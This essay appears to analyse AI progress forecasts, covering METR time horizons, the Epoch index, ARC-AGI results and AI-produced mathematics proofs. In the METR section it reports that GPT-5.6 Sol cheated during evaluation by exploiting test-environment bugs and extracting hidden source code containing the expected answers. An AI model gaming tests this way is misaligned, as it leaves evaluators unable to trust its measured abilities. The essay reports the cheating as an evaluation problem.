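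Some critics replied that he had overlooked constraints that could slow the trends. Others objected to the way he matched factors of ten in effective compute to stages of schooling. The second criticism is more fundamental, because effective compute can be at least roughly measured, but nobody has a unit for the difference in ability between a preschooler and a high-school student, or a reason to think that the same multiple of compute would take a model from high-school level to PhD level. GPT-4 could answer legal and medical questions that no schoolchild could, but it still made mistakes a child would avoid.

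There is also no way to measure unhobbling in advance, so a forecaster can use it to account for almost any shortfall in compute or algorithmic efficiency. When OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and got better results, a critic could say that counting factors of ten had failed. Aschenbrenner could answer that unhobbling had made up the difference, and on a broad reading of the term he would be right.

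Cotra's approach is better here, though its anchors are strange. She had to name a target before calculating a date, and she spread her estimate over 17 orders of magnitude because she didn't know the right target. Aschenbrenner also names a target, a 10,000-fold jump, but it is much narrower, and he bases his argument for it on a single earlier jump.

### The further step to a singularity

Neither forecast depends on an intelligence explosion. Cotra's model projects spending, chip prices and how quickly human researchers will improve their methods, and it stops when a transformative model becomes affordable. Effective compute grows at most exponentially up to that point, and in her version the growth later slows.

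The scaling laws don't imply an explosion either. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, ten times the compute removes about 29 percent of Chinchilla's avoidable loss, and the next factor of ten removes about the same share of what is left. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, the loss falls smoothly towards its floor. A singularity in Good's sense would require AI to make the inputs grow faster and faster, or small reductions in loss to bring ever larger gains in ability.

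Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, extended Cotra's framework in 2023 by letting AI take over part of the work of improving AI. This moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Aschenbrenner also treats automated AI research as a separate step. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that counts the factors of ten, he says only that it would set off "intense feedback loops" and leaves the argument for an intelligence explosion to the next chapter.

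A reader can therefore accept the trend in compute, and even the forecast date for transformative AI, and still expect it to lead to a long boom driven by better machines rather than a singularity. A forecast of a singularity also assumes that research done by AI will keep raising the growth rate. Past growth in training compute can't be used to test that assumption, because people did most of the research behind it.

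## Forecasts built on measured capabilities

Forecasters can track what models can do instead of guessing how much extra compute will improve them, but it is hard to find a scale that lasts. Models usually go from failing a test to scoring nearly perfectly within a few years, and researchers then write a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. High scores can also mislead. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that language models beat people on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a scale that ranks tasks by how long they take people.

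### From timed tasks to a time horizon

A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, the procedure works like this:

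1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with software tools to work with, and a program scores the results.
3. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores.
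4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50 percent.

The curve is a logistic function, which here slopes downwards because longer tasks are harder:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of METR's study, the horizon at 80 percent success was roughly a fifth as long as at 50 percent, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 24-minute tasks 80 percent of the time and ten-hour tasks 20 percent.

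The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. Success rates also vary widely among tasks near the horizon. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also doesn't count a series of short tasks as a long one, so it treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

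### Eight doublings in three years

*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) covers the series up to February 2026. METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in May.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
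| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

Going from 4 minutes to 16 hours takes about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months over the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview.

The estimated doubling time depends on the period measured. METR's original study found about seven months for 2019 to 2025, with a possible acceleration from 2024. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a version of the test with more long tasks, and estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old version had given 109 days since 2024, and part of the drop to 89 came from the change of tasks. By late 2026 the usual figure was four months. Doubling every seven months amounts to growth of 3.3x a year, compared with 8x for every four months and 17x for every 89 days.

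*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January release, estimates the recent pace at 10x a year and forecasts that it will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Toby Ord's argument for a slowdown is essentially the same.

METR also made a mistake in the setting that limits how closely the fitted curve follows the data. When it corrected this in March 2026, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20 percent, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. This has little effect on the trend, because a 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling and delays any given horizon by five or six weeks.

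The margin of error is a bigger problem. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Measured from GPT-5's three hours six months earlier, the low end implies a doubling time of eight months and the high end one of about six weeks. The measurement is therefore consistent with progress having slowed to half its recent pace or sped up to three times that pace. Lee concludes that the acceleration many people saw in early 2026 may be a statistical artefact.

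### Beyond 16 hours

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By 2026 the best models were completing many of the hardest tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Earlier, when the leading models' horizons were shorter, *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks in the range that determined them, so one or two extra successes could noticeably change the result. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning projects, which AI companies train their models to do anyway.

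OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to measure, because it cheated. METR (2026) evaluated it in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Sol's horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated runs with cheating. METR considered none of these values reliable, though it didn't think Sol was far ahead of other leading models.

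In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five other tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget. On 20 November it published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title continues that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities still follow an exponential trend. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

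In the meantime, other people had tried to extend the series indirectly, so the curve that forecasters project forward is itself partly an extrapolation above 16 hours. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index of its own models' benchmark scores to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* cites studies that suggest 17 weeks or more. Seventeen working weeks is 680 hours, about twenty times Todd's estimate, although the two figures may not refer to the same success rate.

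### What a benchmark hour is worth

Critics of the METR chart mostly accept that the horizon has grown but question what it means. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 percent is a low bar when unreliability is the main weakness of generative AI. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's horizon at 4 hours for 80 percent success. By the logistic formula with β = 0.86 and a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, the 99 percent horizon would be under five minutes. That figure assumes the curve holds far from the data, and METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. But METR has found similar growth at 50 and 80 percent success, so a stricter standard greatly shortens the horizon but has little effect on the doubling time.

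Another objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws much of this objection from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, no task requires working with other people or AI agents, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He also thinks the people who set the times were too few and unrepresentative. In his view, we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

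Some errors in the human times don't affect the doubling time. The people METR hires know nothing about a project before they start, and someone familiar with it might finish ten times faster. If so, every horizon in the table is ten times too long, but the doubling time is still right. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, so at four months per doubling, correcting it delays a forecast by about 13 months. The forecast is further off if the error grows with task length or if models improve only on tasks that a program can score.

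Naam argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks their own staff give to AI. According to Naam, the models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart predicts.

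This is the best evidence so far that benchmark hours overstate useful ability. But it may understate progress, because a company's researchers tend to delegate harder tasks as models get better, which keeps the success rate down even when ability rises.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends outside software, in areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, but with time horizons of very different lengths. The data for many of these areas are less robust. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so no single number describes how long a task AI can do.

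### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second yardstick, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many benchmarks instead of using human working times. It works on the same principle as the 2025 study that placed 179 models on one scale. The index assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, and uses a fitted curve to predict a model's score from the difference between the two. It can therefore compare an old model that took only an easy test with a new model that took only a hard one, if a middling model has taken both.

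On this scale GPT-4 scores about 126, o1 142 and GPT-5 150. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. Epoch AI found that the best score rose around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. The 17-point rise from GPT-5 to Astra took 13 months, or about 16 points a year, so the faster pace since 2024 has been fairly steady.

A steady gain in points corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Naam reports that among the models METR measured, each doubling of the 80 percent horizon went with a gain of about five points. At fifteen points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which matches the estimates from METR's own data. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the five-point rule was fitted to those same horizons, but it does suggest that the growth isn't peculiar to METR's choice of tasks.

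Progress may have been steady only among released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and found that the company's version of the index, which includes unreleased models, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models can still see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

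METR itself warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later change in pace look bigger than it was, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Catching up can make one company's index rise faster while the industry's frontier keeps moving at the same speed.

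### Why a ceiling would be hard to see

When METR introduced the time horizon, it found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected a logistic curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

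Both points follow from comparing a logistic curve with an exponential that starts at the same level and growth rate. When the logistic curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, the exponential is 1/(1 − f) times as high, and the logistic curve's growth rate has fallen to 1 − f times its original value.

| Share of the ceiling reached | How far the exponential is above the S-curve | Fall in the S-curve's growth rate |
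|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 25% | 33% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 900% | 90% |

Suppose that time horizons have a ceiling of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that Mythos Preview's is 16 hours. Exponential growth without a ceiling would have reached 17.8 hours by now. The ceiling would have lengthened the doubling time from, say, 4 months to 4.4. METR couldn't detect either difference, because its interval for a single model runs from 5 hours to 66.

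The two curves would diverge quickly after that. Over about 25 months, the S-curve would go from 16 hours to 144, nine-tenths of its ceiling, while the exponential would reach 1,440 hours, or nine months of full-time work. The ceiling is hard to estimate from today's data because small differences in the measured slowdown imply very different ceilings. If growth seems to have slowed by 2 percent, the implied ceiling is 50 times the current horizon, but if it seems to have slowed by 20 percent, the implied ceiling is only five times the current horizon.

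METR is right that the data contain no evidence for a logistic curve, but they also contain little evidence against one, unless its ceiling is close. Choosing between the curves requires knowing what drives the growth, and the limits on money, electricity and training data are reasons to expect growth to slow at some point.

### Three waves of AI

One paper claims to have found the S-curve. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, model the history of AI as a series of waves, each of which grows, slows and levels off before the next takes over. Their formula adds up several logistic curves:

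L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

For wave i, aᵢ is the ceiling, mᵢ is the year of fastest growth, and a larger wᵢ makes the wave last longer.

Their main dataset is the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They fit three waves to it:

| Wave | Systems it adds in the end | Year of fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 |
| Third (deep learning) | 1,665 | 2024 |

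Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis with the number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023, this time using a single logistic curve, and again found the fastest growth around 2024. They also fitted curves to the number of internet users and the number of transistors in new graphics chips. These curves level off after 2035, which they interpret as a sign of future shortages of data and computing power. They conclude that deep learning will decline around 2035 to 2040 without a fundamental innovation, and that a singularity is therefore unlikely in the foreseeable future.

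The range of dates comes from a rule of thumb that a wave is over two standard deviations past its midpoint, when a logistic curve has reached 97 percent of its ceiling. That point is 2040 for the systems and 2036 for the papers. The fitted constants imply about 96 new notable systems a year at the peak in 2024 and about 10 a year in 2040. The decline is in the rate at which new systems appear, and the total in 2040 would still be about twice that of 2023.

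The three waves fit the data with an R² of 0.9996 (1 would be a perfect fit), against 0.945 for a single exponential. Jin and colleagues say this strongly refutes the view that AI will keep growing exponentially. But a sum of three logistic curves has ten adjustable constants, so it is almost certain to fit a history with two slow periods better than one exponential does.

The runner-up in their comparison is a formula from the study of financial bubbles, in which growth accelerates towards a critical date. Its R² is 0.9995. On a standard measure that penalises extra constants, where lower is better, it scores 168.9 and the three-wave model scores 168.6. The wave model has smaller percentage errors, but by the other measures the data support a curve that levels off about as well as one that heads for a singularity.

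Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, from industry and from collaborations between them, and these don't agree with the curve for all systems. In the separate curves, the current wave grows fastest in 2017, 2022 and 2021 respectively, but in the curve for all systems it grows fastest in 2024. The three separate ceilings for the current wave add up to about 1,190 systems, while the ceiling for all systems is 1,665. Unless many systems belong to none of the three groups, these fits can't all be right.

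A more basic problem is that the count weights every notable system equally. GPT-6 Astra and a 1950s chess program each add one to the total. A field can produce fewer new systems while those systems become much more capable, as would happen if a few companies built very large models that everyone else used. If capabilities had grown fastest in 2024, growth in the Epoch index should have slowed by 2026, but it hasn't.

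The model also can't represent unlimited growth, because every logistic term has a ceiling. It doesn't predict when a fourth wave will start, although Jin and colleagues expect one as gains from deep learning run out. Their first three waves give little sign that progress is fading over the long run, since the second ceiling is 4 times the first and the third is 26 times the second. These ratios are compatible with Kurzweil's long-held view that successive S-curves can add up to an accelerating trend.

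### How the population forecast went wrong

A model that fits past data well can also overpredict, as did the 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, in which world population became infinite in 2026. Their formula for population was 179 billion divided by (2026.87 − t) to the power 0.99, where t is the year. They argued that people who can communicate pool their efforts against nature, so a larger population should grow faster, which is the same kind of feedback loop as Good's.

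For a while, the world's population exceeded the formula's predictions. The formula gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were already about 4 billion, so a forecaster checking it after 15 years might have called it cautious. But it gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion, and 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. The date on which the predicted population becomes infinite, 13 November 2026, passed a week before METR released its updated chart.

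The total population was a poor warning sign because it still seemed to fit the formula after the percentage growth rate had peaked in the 1960s. By 2000 the formula required growth of 3.7 percent a year, but the actual rate was about 1.3 percent because families almost everywhere were having fewer children. The earlier totals gave no sign that family size would fall.

Thorstad uses this case to argue that anyone who predicts a singularity must give reasons why fast growth will last through many orders of magnitude. The same requirement applies to anyone who predicts a plateau from a fitted ceiling. For time horizons, the doubling time is more informative than a new record, since new models would break records whether fast growth continued or slowed toward a ceiling.

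### What a longer horizon would mean

If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would go from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 28 months. Some forecasters use calculations like this to date the automation of AI research. They have to assume how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can automate that research, and nobody knows the right length. While growth is exponential, this choice has a limited effect on the date. Going from month-long tasks to year-long ones takes under four doublings, or about 14 months at this rate.

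Exponential growth in task length would not be an intelligence explosion, because the doubling time would stay the same. In METR's data, the doubling time shortened once, from seven months to about four, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, and a single new technique could cause that. If the doubling time kept shortening, on a suite with enough long tasks to measure it, that would be evidence for Good's loop.

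Even an infinite horizon would not show that a singularity is near. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 percent, so a system that succeeded more than half the time at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition. On a chart, this would look like a hyperbola reaching its final date, even though AI had only become about as dependable as people on long projects. That would be momentous and might come close to AGI, but AI's abilities could still improve slowly afterwards.

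The type of task matters as much as its length. METR's series consists mainly of tasks that a program can check. If AI improved only at those, people would still have to choose the experiments and judge the results. The evaluations that METR asked models to design required this kind of judgment, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. This is a single observation from a small sample, so it can't show how soon models will get better at such work.

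## Tests of whether deep learning copes with unfamiliar problems

According to the exhaustion version of the sceptical argument, researchers have already got most of what deep learning can give. Unfamiliar problems are a good test of this claim, because a network that only matches new cases to old ones should fail on them however large it gets. Critics predicted this failure in some detail between 2018 and 2024, and one of them, the AI researcher François Chollet, built a test for it.

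### The limits Marcus predicted

Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" in January 2018, three months after Somers suggested a plateau. He listed ten limits of deep learning and concluded that it would have to be combined with other techniques to reach AGI. He most wanted to add symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to codes that stand for things, as algebra does with x and y. The rule x = y + 2 works for any y, including numbers nobody has tried. A neural network learns from examples, and Marcus expected it to make mistakes on cases very different from those examples.

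Marcus gave several examples in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). An image-recognition system mistook an apple for an iPod because someone had put a piece of paper reading "iPod" in front of it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, continued a story about a thirsty person whose cranberry juice contained a teaspoon of grape juice with "drink it. You are now dead." In a 2021 contest at NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time, a program built on symbols outscored the best deep-learning entries three to one. Marcus also doubted that scaling laws would help, because they describe how well a model predicts words, and larger models were already improving less at truthfulness and common sense.

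The table compares the ten limits of 2018 with the position in late 2026.

| Limit | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Needs far more data than a person does | Remains in training, but a trained model can learn a new game about as fast as people |
| Transfers badly to new situations | Much eased in puzzles, games and mathematics |
| Handles nested structure badly, such as clauses within clauses | Largely gone in language and computer code |
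| Struggles to infer what a text leaves unsaid | Much eased |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Much eased, since training on text supplies a great deal |
| Confuses correlation with cause | Eased where a model can experiment, unclear elsewhere |
| Works in ways people can't follow | Remains |
| Assumes a stable world | Remains, because the weights stay fixed after training |
| Gives answers that people can't fully trust | Remains |
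| Is hard to engineer with | Remains in part |

Of deep learning's limits, those on ability have eased most and those on dependability least. NetHack was a good example of the limits on ability in 2021. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. Marcus was wrong if he meant that deep learning was close to its ceiling in 2022. His claim that it needed additions is harder to refute, because developers did add things.

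### Puzzles with a new rule every time

Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019, while working at Google, and designed it so that memorised patterns would be of little use. Each puzzle gives two to six examples of a coloured grid and the grid it turns into, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid (Cognizant, *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, 2026).

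Suppose the first example has a two-cell blue bar on the left and a four-cell green square on the right, and only the square remains in the answer. The rule might be to keep the green shape, the right-hand shape or the largest shape. In the second example, a five-cell red cross is to the left of a single green cell, and only the cross remains. That rules out colour and position, so the solver should keep the largest shape in the new grid. Most people find this easy. The next puzzle has a different rule, so remembering the answer to this one doesn't help.

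The language model GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5 percent in 2024 despite a huge increase in training compute. The forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* presents a keynote from that August in which Chollet argued that language models could not scale to AGI and that their apparent progress in weak areas came from brittle fixes. Four months after the keynote, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 percent, and 88 percent with far more computation per puzzle.

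| Version | Task | Scores, in order of date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | Find the rule behind a few grids | GPT-3 0%, GPT-4o 5%, o3 76%, GPT-6 Astra 98.5% |
| 2 (2025) | Combine several rules in one puzzle | GPT-4.5 0%, o3 3%, GPT-6 Astra 95% |
| 3 (2026) | Learn a small game without instructions | GPT-5.5 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 30.2%, GPT-6 Astra 62.7% or 99.9% |

Astra's scores on versions 1 and 2 come from a table in OpenAI's own launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reported an early o3 score of 1 to 2 percent on version 2, and the later official figure was 3 percent. o3 had nearly mastered version 1, but by either figure it failed almost completely when a puzzle combined several ideas, which seemed to support Chollet. About a year and a half later, Astra solved nearly all of those puzzles too.

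Each version lasted a shorter time than the one before, but this is poor evidence of acceleration, because the later versions appeared when models were already stronger and AI companies had begun to take the test seriously. OpenAI, for example, had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles.

High scores on version 1 also required less intelligence than Chollet had hoped. Cognizant trained a transformer with only 75 million weights solely on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. Its designers had built the grids' two-dimensional layout into the network. It solved about 76 percent of version 1's public test puzzles after a little over four hours of training and testing on one graphics chip. On version 2 it solved only about 17 percent. This fits Darwiche's view that we can learn more about the task than about the method from a success, at least for version 1. That view doesn't explain the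 success of Astra, a general-purpose model that does well on all three versions and at much else.

### Why Astra has two scores on version 3

Version 3 consists of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people.

A model needs a harness to play a game. This software shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it remembers between moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike and keeps only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses the record when it gets long. Astra's best score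 was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter.

OpenAI had investigated in July why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly, and found that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after each move. Sol then had to work the game out again without the plan behind its earlier moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while Sol produced a sixth as much output.

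Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent on its lowest setting, which uses no extended reasoning. With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2 percent on that setting and 62.7 percent on the highest. The adapter run that scored 99.9 percent was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7 and 7.8, still a large improvement. The Standard score is the fair one for ranking models, but the adapter score seems more relevant to whether a deep-learning system can learn an unfamiliar game, because a human player doesn't forget the plan after every move and the adapter supplies no knowledge of the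 games. ARC Prize, however, thinks a future AGI should manage with the simpler Standard harness.

Other harness results need more caution. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 percent to nearly 100 percent. That may be true, but the company is describing its own product, and designers can build their own understanding of the games into a harness.

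The most surprising result is that Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median for each level from those who finished it. It had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. It still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

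### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that Epoch collected from mathematicians, is a harder test of reasoning, though a program can still check the answers. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected edition, and soon afterwards it solved the last one. But someone already knew the answer to every problem, and OpenAI, which paid for the creation of FrontierMath, has had access to many of its problems and solutions.

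Open problems avoid that weakness because they have no known answer to leak, but somebody has to establish that a solution is right and new. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then a vice president of OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found solutions in published papers that the keeper of a website about the problems didn't know of.

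OpenAI had much better evidence by the following summer. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems, and each result cost less than $2,000 of computation. It supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every logical step. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

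On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of all the problems it tried. That would be a low score on an exam, but it is remarkably high for problems that specialists had failed to solve. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others proved or disproved a general statement in some other way.

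The most striking claim concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Before October, nobody had excluded zeros from any vertical strip between that line and the line where the real part is 1. The new paper excludes zeros with a real part above 7/8. (Alpöge's announcement about the full hypothesis came the next month.) The result has a Lean proof, and someone outside the company has rerun the check. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the zeta function, so the proof is unlikely to establish something else by mistake.

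Most of the other results had weaker support. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error in one that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised another 14. A company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* said that about half the results were released without full verification. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the problems, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

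A Lean proof guarantees that its conclusion follows, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found such a mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

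Later in October OpenAI announced that it had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. It released the proof, and The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes the company as saying that Lean had verified it. But OpenAI kept its 1,147-page proof of a quantum physics result private while five physicists examined it, so outsiders have no reason yet to count that result.

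In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority, because he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. This objection of principle is a good reason to want clearer papers, but it matters less for the exhaustion argument, which concerns whether the system can find correct proofs, not whether people have understood them.

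Checking proofs is also getting faster. In September, Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean code, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

Meanwhile, mathematicians are finding AI useful in their work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

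### The old method or the additions?

Astra and its rivals still learn through backpropagation, but developers have added much to the original method of training a network to imitate text. They use reinforcement learning, let models reason at length before answering, preserve that reasoning between steps and sometimes search through many candidate solutions.

ARC-AGI results give a rough idea of what raised the scores. If OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o's base model, as SemiAnalysis says, the jump from GPT-4o's 5 percent to o3's 76 percent on version 1 came mainly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. On version 3, better memory raised the score of an unchanged model. Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent with the same harness, so that gain reflects a better model. OpenAI credits initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment research for Astra, but doesn't say how much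 each contributed.

In another experiment, Astra could write and run code while it played, and it visibly used search. For a maze game, it started with a program that found routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and tested its predictions against what happened on the screen. This is the kind of symbol manipulation Marcus recommended, except that a neural network wrote the rules. Astra scored 99.9 percent without these tools, although it did keep track of the games in an algebra-like shorthand it invented as it played.

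The public evidence about mathematics is more limited. OpenAI says one agent working from one prompt produced nearly all the October results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). That rules out thousands of agents working together, but a single agent can try and discard many approaches in three hours. The zeta result did not come from this standard procedure and probably took far more computation.

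If the original recipe produced most of the progress, the exhaustion version is false. If the additions did, a narrower claim still holds, that training on text alone would have stalled well short of current results. Marcus and Chollet can fairly say they predicted this. But developers supplied what was missing within a few years and kept backpropagation, so the narrower claim gives no reason to expect a plateau now. A better reason to expect one is that the additions also have limits. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that the gains from longer reasoning typically level off.

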